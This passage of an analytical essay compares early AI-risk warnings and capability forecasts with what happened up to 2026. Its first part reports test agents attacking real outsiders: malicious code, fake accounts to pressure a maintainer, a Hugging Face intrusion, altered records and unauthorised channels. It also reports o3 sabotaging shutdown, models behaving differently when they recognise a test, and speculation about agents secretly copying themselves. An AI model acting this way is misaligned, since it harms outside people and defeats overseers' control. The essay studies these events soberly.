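The UK's AISI found a similar problem the same month, after asking Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures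 in AISI's incident* (2026). The attack did no harm.

Anthropic also found four cases in its own testing in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of bad aims than the British one, because the models had received false information about where they were.

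All these incidents closely fit Russell's argument. The objective was to obtain an answer or pass a test, and it did not include the interests of Hugging Face or the software maintainer. The testers had not asked for any of the damage.

### Did the agents seek power?

Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals has mixed support. The agents at OpenAI gained access to other systems, recruited helpers and altered records without being told to, because doing so helped with their assigned goal, which is the pattern he described.

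But some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, and risked failing their exercises, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Bostrom's argument might suggest that they would protect themselves instead. An agent that cared only about its own exercise would have had no reason to volunteer. The behaviour is consistent with Bostrom's theory if the agents had come to care about the group's success, but the theory did not predict that they would.

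Evidence that models resist shutdown comes mostly from staged experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a set of problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 attempts. Palisade suggested that training might have rewarded the model more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. If so, the cause was reward hacking, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed as a risk in 2016, rather than any concern for survival. An operator would see the same behaviour in either case.

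AISI also tested for a more worrying form of the behaviour, in which a model tries to sabotage safety research without being prompted. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did this in the April 2026 tests, but AISI warned that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test. Bostrom had described the same problem, writing that a system might behave well only while being examined. His claim is hard to refute because a good test result never fully counts against it.

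AI researchers were doubtful about power-seeking. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them how likely some of the most advanced AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not.

### Fraud, fake media and hacking

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove a trade-off that limits criminals. An attacker can send the same crude message to a million people, or research one victim and write a convincing message, which works better but takes skilled labour. If a machine does the research and writing, the attacker can send convincing messages to everyone, perhaps without speaking the victims' language. The report also predicted realistic imitation of voices, manipulated video and more automated hacking.

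The forecasts of impersonation were good. In 2019, within the report's five-year period, a British energy company lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its parent company, and its insurer blamed voice-imitation software. Brundage's group had thought that chatbots would "perhaps eventually" pass for another person in a video chat. In early 2024, about a year after that period ended, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues.

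These cases show that the methods work, but not how much fraud AI has added. Criminals impersonated executives by email long before 2018, and language models could improve their messages without increasing the number of victims.

The political forecasts are harder to score. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The report had described this kind of deception. But when Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections that year, they found no intent to deceive in about half of them, and thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. The report warned that such techniques "may also undermine" truthful public debate, which is too hedged a claim to earn much credit.

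AI's hacking ability advanced very quickly, but only after the five-year period. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

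Real attackers were using such abilities by then. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

The 2018 report covered only deliberate misuse and left accidents to other researchers. The incidents of 2026 don't fit neatly into either category, because they caused the kind of damage a hostile hacker might cause, but no person had intended it. AISI called this "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

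### A route they did not foresee

The people who issued the early warnings did not foresee how AI would become so capable. Bostrom discussed several routes to superintelligence, including simulated brains and programs that rewrite themselves, but not a network that learned by predicting human writing. Aaronson recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was warning about AI before Bostrom's book, seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Sceptics did not foresee the role of text prediction either. In 2014 it occurred to Aaronson that training a program on all the text on the internet should produce a much better chatbot, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. One reader told him that his reasons had been right and Yudkowsky's wrong, even though Yudkowsky had reached the correct conclusion and he had not.

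AI's unexpected development through language models weakens one part of Bostrom's argument. He thought it would be extremely hard to express human values in a form a machine could use, because nobody knows how to define happiness in computer code. A language model has read millions of descriptions of what people want and can usually tell what a request means. This makes a disaster caused by a machine taking an instruction too literally less likely than it seemed in 2014.

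Bostrom had also pointed out that a machine might understand what people meant and not act on it, and this has held up well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British incident in simulations and asked the model about the people involved. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

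The people who gave the early warnings also did not count on being able to read an AI's reasoning. Current agents are built on language models and write out much of their reasoning in words. METR had about 1,300 records of this reasoning from OpenAI, and learned from them why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The reasoning isn't always reliable, though. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this were invalid.

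"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has needed less revision than Bostrom's book. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind AlphaGo. The first large language models learned mainly to predict text, which gave them little opportunity to game a score. Companies later added extensive reinforcement learning to turn these models into agents that could finish long tasks, and this training led to the problems the paper had listed.

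### Dated alarms

Musk's forecast that something seriously dangerous would happen within five or ten years was wrong on both timeframes. The Hugging Face attack came about 20 months after the ten-year period ended in November 2024. He wrote only of a "risk", as his defenders could point out, but no event could have proved him wrong on that reading.

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 in 2019 was premature. The company correctly identified the type of danger but underestimated how capable a model had to be to pose it.

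Ajeya Cotra, another of the METR investigators, wrote in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can score that claim, because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. But Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also made a forecast that can be checked. She thought that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the best agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. This forecast is about capability, so it could come true without any agent doing so. One reader listed possible ways for AI to take over, from stolen nuclear weapons to a robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be available so soon.

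Bostrom's forecast of a fast takeoff has no date, because it covers only what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. Researchers mostly disagreed with him about the speed. In the 2016 survey, they were asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed and to estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years and within thirty. AI Impacts reports median answers of 10% and 50%. The 2023 respondents gave 10% and 60%.

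Progress since 2014 has been fast but not sudden in Bostrom's sense. Models have improved publicly over years, with several companies' models staying close in capability. AI now speeds up AI research, which is how Bostrom and Hawking expected a takeoff to begin, but people still choose the priorities and check the results.

### What researchers thought of the danger

Several surveys have asked machine-learning researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

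| Survey | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | Not given |
| 2019, by a different team | 2% | Not given |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%, but the mean fell, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The success of ChatGPT therefore did not make the typical researcher more afraid of extinction. Researchers did become less hopeful between 2016 and 2022, when their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. It was still 10% in 2023.

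The 5% figure may be less precise than it looks. AI Impacts suggested that it could reflect people's difficulty with small probabilities, since a person who thinks something is unlikely but possible may write "5%" without weighing it against 1%. The wording of the question also matters. Three more direct questions about extinction produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

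Russell's argument gained support over the same period. In 2016, two-thirds of researchers thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. By 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from about half to 70%. Most researchers still did not think working on Russell's problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

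### How much do the incidents prove?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that the incidents of 2026 support the larger warnings. All of them happened in tests that asked models to hack something, so the models chose the wrong target but did not start hacking unprompted. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, a mistake also left AISI's exercises with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

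Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* adds that AISI saw no clear indication that the models would behave the same way outside tests.

Such incidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. In most of those records, the model had no opportunity to break into anything, so the failure rate can't be calculated as four in 481 million. Even so, if the models had a general tendency to attack outsiders, the search should have found more cases.

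The harm was also small. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but Bostrom and Hawking had warned about human extinction. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system trying very hard to complete its task. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not disconnected the computers from the internet.

Part of the sceptics' case is weaker than it seems. The testers had removed filters that block requests for help with hacking, but not the training that is supposed to make a model respect limits. AISI had assumed that this training would be enough to keep the models from manipulating real people. The impossible exercises can't explain everything either, since Engadget reports that some agents chose a harmful method even when they had instructions for the intended one. Järviniemi and colleagues' results also make it harder to excuse Mythos 5 on the grounds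 that it thought everyone was simulated.

The agents were only trying to complete their tasks, but this supports the warnings, because Russell and Bostrom had argued that a machine could do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. As for disconnecting the computers, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents and failed. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack.

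The small scale of the harm does little to show whether Bostrom or his critics were right. His argument concerned much more capable machines, so both sides would have expected limited damage from the models of 2026. The incidents are strong evidence that capable models sometimes ignore limits to reach a goal and that companies can fail to contain them, but weak evidence about whether such a failure could become permanent.

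### The claims that are still open

Nobody has seen an AI system keep an aim of its own for months while people tried to remove it. The agents at OpenAI came closest because they passed work from one run to the next, but their project lasted days and its aim was to pass a test. An agent outside a staged experiment that tried to preserve its goals through retraining would be much better evidence for Bostrom's argument.

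Nobody can test how fast a takeoff would be until AI can do research without people. If AI then needs decades to far surpass human ability, Bostrom and Hawking will have been wrong about the speed, and people will have had time to correct mistakes.

The claim that AI could end the human race may never be settled, even if the risk was real. Researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance thought it probably would not happen. If it never does, their Brier score will be 0.0025, slightly worse than the 0 of someone who gave it no chance.

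## What separated the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones?

A forecast's accuracy depended much more on its subject and method than on the forecaster's expertise, skill or early concern about AI risk. People mostly expected AI to master mental skills later than it did, and expected robots, driverless cars and lost jobs sooner than they came. Forecasts that extended a measured trend also tended to be more accurate than those that argued AI lacked some essential ability.

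### Expertise

For a few years, researchers seemed to have shown that AI experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew this conclusion from 95 predictions of human-level AI, each reduced to a single year. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

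They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's likely death, so they rejected the theory.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of researchers, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person reached a prediction. Experts who gave reasons could be counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion could be counted as experts. Brooks, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but it came 18 months after Brooks had cited their finding in his essay telling readers not to fear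 AI.

AI Impacts sorted the same collection by occupation in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2031 for futurists, 2033 for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. None of these dates has passed, so they don't show which group is more accurate. Optimists may also be more likely to join the field, and AI Impacts guessed that drawing on optimistic groups makes the median date about two decades earlier, roughly the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

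Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that other evidence against the experts still held after the error was corrected. The experts contradicted one another, many had already been wrong, and psychologists would expect experts to do badly at this kind of task. People develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people forecasting human-level AI have neither opportunity.

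The collection is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in a trimmed version came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s made 18, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. The organisation that gathered the forecasts had ties to the futurists, so it may have missed what other researchers were saying.

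Famous quotations make the early experts look worse than they were. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought they would take more than 50. Hardly anyone quotes that 42%. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports a rough comparison in which surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

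Part of the difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasts from 2014 to 2018 seems to be whether the forecaster's expertise covered what the outcome depended on. Gans made this point about Hinton and radiology, and it also fits Brooks, who was right about robots in homes but wrong about language. This explanation has exceptions too. Brooks was probably too cautious about driverless taxis, and machine-learning researchers were off by decades on mathematics, which is close to their own work. As Grace and colleagues caution about their later survey, being an expert in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting it.

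### General forecasting skill

Superforecasters have good records on other subjects, so they might have avoided the experts' mistakes. The best test is a tournament on threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Large language models already existed by then, so the tournament can't show how superforecasters would have done in 2016.

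By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. On four measures of AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
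| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups also expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, but superforecasters were closer. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

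Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. General forecasting skill therefore exists, but it gave superforecasters no advantage over experts on AI.

Results from other contests differ on which group does better. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* describes two contests organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and experts underestimated it even more. Superforecasters have also come to expect faster progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

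Nor is accuracy in the tournament any guide to who is right about catastrophe, since it was unrelated to participants' views of long-term risk.

### The type of claim

Capability forecasts and deployment forecasts went wrong in different ways, and so did forecasts about mental and physical work. The table gives ten well-known examples.

| Forecast | Type | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves publishable theorems by 2059 (2016 survey) | Capability | Mental | Over 30 years sooner, on problems people supplied |
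| AI writes a good school essay by 2026 (2016 survey) | Capability | Mental | About three years sooner |
| AI cannot supply empathy (Lee, 2018) | Capability | Mental | Wrong about written replies |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest (Hinton, 2016) | Capability | Mental | Later, and only for some scans |
| A robot folds laundry by 2022 (2016 survey) | Capability | Physical | Not by early 2023 |
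| No robot copes with almost any home before 2026 (Brooks, 2018) | Capability | Physical | Right |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Deployment | Mental | Wrong so far, with about 10% more |
| Robots take half of existing jobs in 10 to 20 years (press reports, 2017) | Deployment | Both | Employment has grown |
| Ford runs ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 (Ford, 2016) | Deployment | Physical | Did not happen |
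| No taxi stops anywhere in part of a city without a driver before 2032 (Brooks, 2018) | Deployment | Physical | Mixed, with a similar service by January 2025 |

AI did better than forecast in three of the four mental capabilities, but three of the four deployment forecasts expected too much change too soon. These examples are hand-picked, so they can only suggest a pattern.

The two exceptions help explain the pattern. Reading scans is a mental skill, but radiology needed software for hundreds of conditions. Driverless taxis are physical, but Waymo could introduce them one city at a time, while a robot in an unfamiliar house has to cope with whatever is there.

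Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he predicts what share of American ride-hailing trips will be driverless. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. He assumed it would double every year, reaching about 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suspects experts gave too little weight to regulation and the work of launching in each city.

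Deployment isn't always slow, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers can pay for software as soon as it is available, without waiting for a factory or a city permit. A safer rule is that deployment lags when it requires new equipment, official permission or a reorganised workplace.

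### Trends and missing ingredients

Most forecasters either extended a trend or argued that AI lacked something it would need. In the 2022 tournament, a simple formula that extended the current trend beat individual participants. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the formula.

The 2025 survey is also evidence for relying on trends when forecasting. Its respondents came close on four of five AI tests, but on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they forecast a top score of 62% and the best model got 82%. Epoch AI read their explanations and suspected that many had ignored the existing trend because the exercises looked hard.

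But trends don't always continue. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, rose from 2% to 24% with one model, OpenAI's o3. Many respondents expected the AI companies' revenue to keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

A trend in one quantity is also a poor guide to another. Kurzweil based his forecasts largely on the growth of computing power, and his 2029 date for the Turing test looks much better than it did in 2018. Yet Luu recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that a 2022 review of predictions by Kurzweil and other futurists found both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had pointed out ten years earlier that forecasters can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but not how long it will take to have a new idea. An argument from computing power to human-level AI therefore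 works only if no new idea is needed, which most people who made the argument never showed.

People who argued that AI lacked a necessary ingredient were sometimes right about the programs of their day. Muehlhauser found Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described job. This describes a neural network well, but Shannon did not say when such a machine would arrive.

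Brooks and Lee went further and treated what machines lacked as a reason to think the ability was centuries away or impossible. But knowing what a machine lacks does little to help predict how long it will take to add. Language models soon had much of what Brooks had listed, although robots still lack good manual dexterity.

Some people who feared AI also expected progress to depend on a key insight. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power discovering how to build an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that the last decade of progress fits Hanson's view better, although he did not foresee deep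 learning either.

### Wording

Small differences in how a question is worded can move the answer by decades. In the 2016 survey, researchers drawn at random from the same pool gave dates 77 years apart for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every job. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* notes that Grace had meant "task" to include whole occupations. Even with a single definition, different ways of asking can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

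The rules for resolving a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's opinion of AI does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance at about 20% by 2030. Mayland said 40% by 2030 but only 2% by 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, won't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication. A proof published in December 2026 could not count before December 2028.

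People who report forecasts can also misread the wording of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, treated a question about what the panel would say as a question about what would happen. The institute corrected the error after readers noticed it.

Question wording explains much of the disagreement between forecasts, but it has not explained which forecasts were accurate. For instance, the 2016 survey worded its milestone questions in two ways, and the best-case scores for the two wordings are too close to show that either produced more accurate forecasts.

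### Confidence and personal stakes

Confident statements often fared badly, including Hinton's about radiologists and Lee's about machine empathy. But Brooks was just as blunt about robots for groundskeeping, and he was right.

Part of the apparent link between confidence and error exists because people quote bold mistakes and forget cautious ones. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy estimated that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range almost certain to be right but too wide to help anyone plan. The researchers in the 2016 survey made a forecast that sounded cautious but was still wrong. They gave AI only a 5% chance of proving publishable theorems within ten years, which means they were 95% confident that it wouldn't.

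Financial interests had a clearer effect on accuracy. Car executives had products to promote and investors to reassure, and by Brooks's count all 18 of their predictions with dates up to 2025 failed. But a financial interest does not make a forecast wrong. Ford's date for driverless taxis was closer than Brooks's, and Brooks was right about household robots even though his company competes with the makers of humanoids.

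Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as useful evidence because investors risk their own money. But in 2015, the lack of preparation by banks and insurers was misleading. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, assumed they would be getting ready if AI were about to transform the economy, and he took their inaction as a reason to dismiss the idea.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy should produce better forecasts than giving them a stake in a product, but participants in the 2022 tournament were rewarded for accuracy and still underestimated AI.

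### Early concern about AI risk

In 2015 Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed by how much they talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that this focus might be a serious mistake. Matthews (2026) says in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he was wrong and now trusts this community much more.

The forecasters Matthews credits took seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society, at a time when he dismissed it. He does not claim that they agreed with one another or were right about everything. His more recent examples include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says it is on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. He discloses that he now works for the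 foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

The 2025 survey is a fairer test than examples chosen in hindsight. Three-quarters of its respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
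|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the test results well, but they overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue. Their record covers only one year, and the survey had no comparison group of people who were not worried about AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. The survey therefore shows that people worried about AI can forecast well, but not that their worry helped.

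The community's older forecasts were much worse. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Two years later he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. The essay on his record says that it picked his worst examples and that a complete review would make him look better. He has also disowned his work from before 2003. Still, a list of the community's successes that leaves out such forecasts is just as selective. Matthews himself mentions the poor record of the Extropians, a group of futurists, some of whom are among Muehlhauser's 18 futurists from the 1990s.

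Matthews's memory of the 2015 conference may also mislead, because he has more reason to remember attendees who later succeeded than those whose predictions came to nothing. The people he recalls meeting include Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its Claude models.

The community may also have helped cause the rapid progress it predicted. One reader discussing *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the community had made the race to build AI start earlier by interesting future company founders in the subject. henryaj raises a similar possibility in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. If so, the community's forecast of rapid progress was partly self-fulfilling and deserves less credit as foresight.

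Taking the early arrival of advanced AI seriously seems to have mattered more for forecast accuracy than worrying about AI. Kurzweil gave early dates and was enthusiastic about the future machines would bring, while Russell was worried but thought superintelligence was decades away.

### How few separate tests there are

Dozens of forecasts can now be judged, but many of the results have the same cause. Large language models brought progress on essays and mathematics sooner than researchers predicted, and on machines' understanding of people sooner than Brooks predicted. They also proved Lee wrong about written empathy. These errors are closer to one surprise than to several separate failures. The difficulty of handling objects explains both why the laundry forecast was wrong and why Brooks was right about household robots. Regulation, cost and the variety of tasks within a job account for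 much of what happened to radiologists and to employment generally. Most of the results therefore come from about three developments, too few to rule out many theories of what made forecasts accurate.

The difference between types of claim is the best-supported explanation, because the tournament's climate forecasts were also too optimistic about building and installing equipment. The tournament and the 2025 survey also suggest that forecasts were more accurate when they followed trends, at least over a few years. Relevant expertise is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it depends heavily on Brooks and Hinton. The effect of early concern about AI risk can't be separated from the effect of expecting AI to arrive soon.

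Sarma and colleagues identify the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as a basic weakness of the whole field. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
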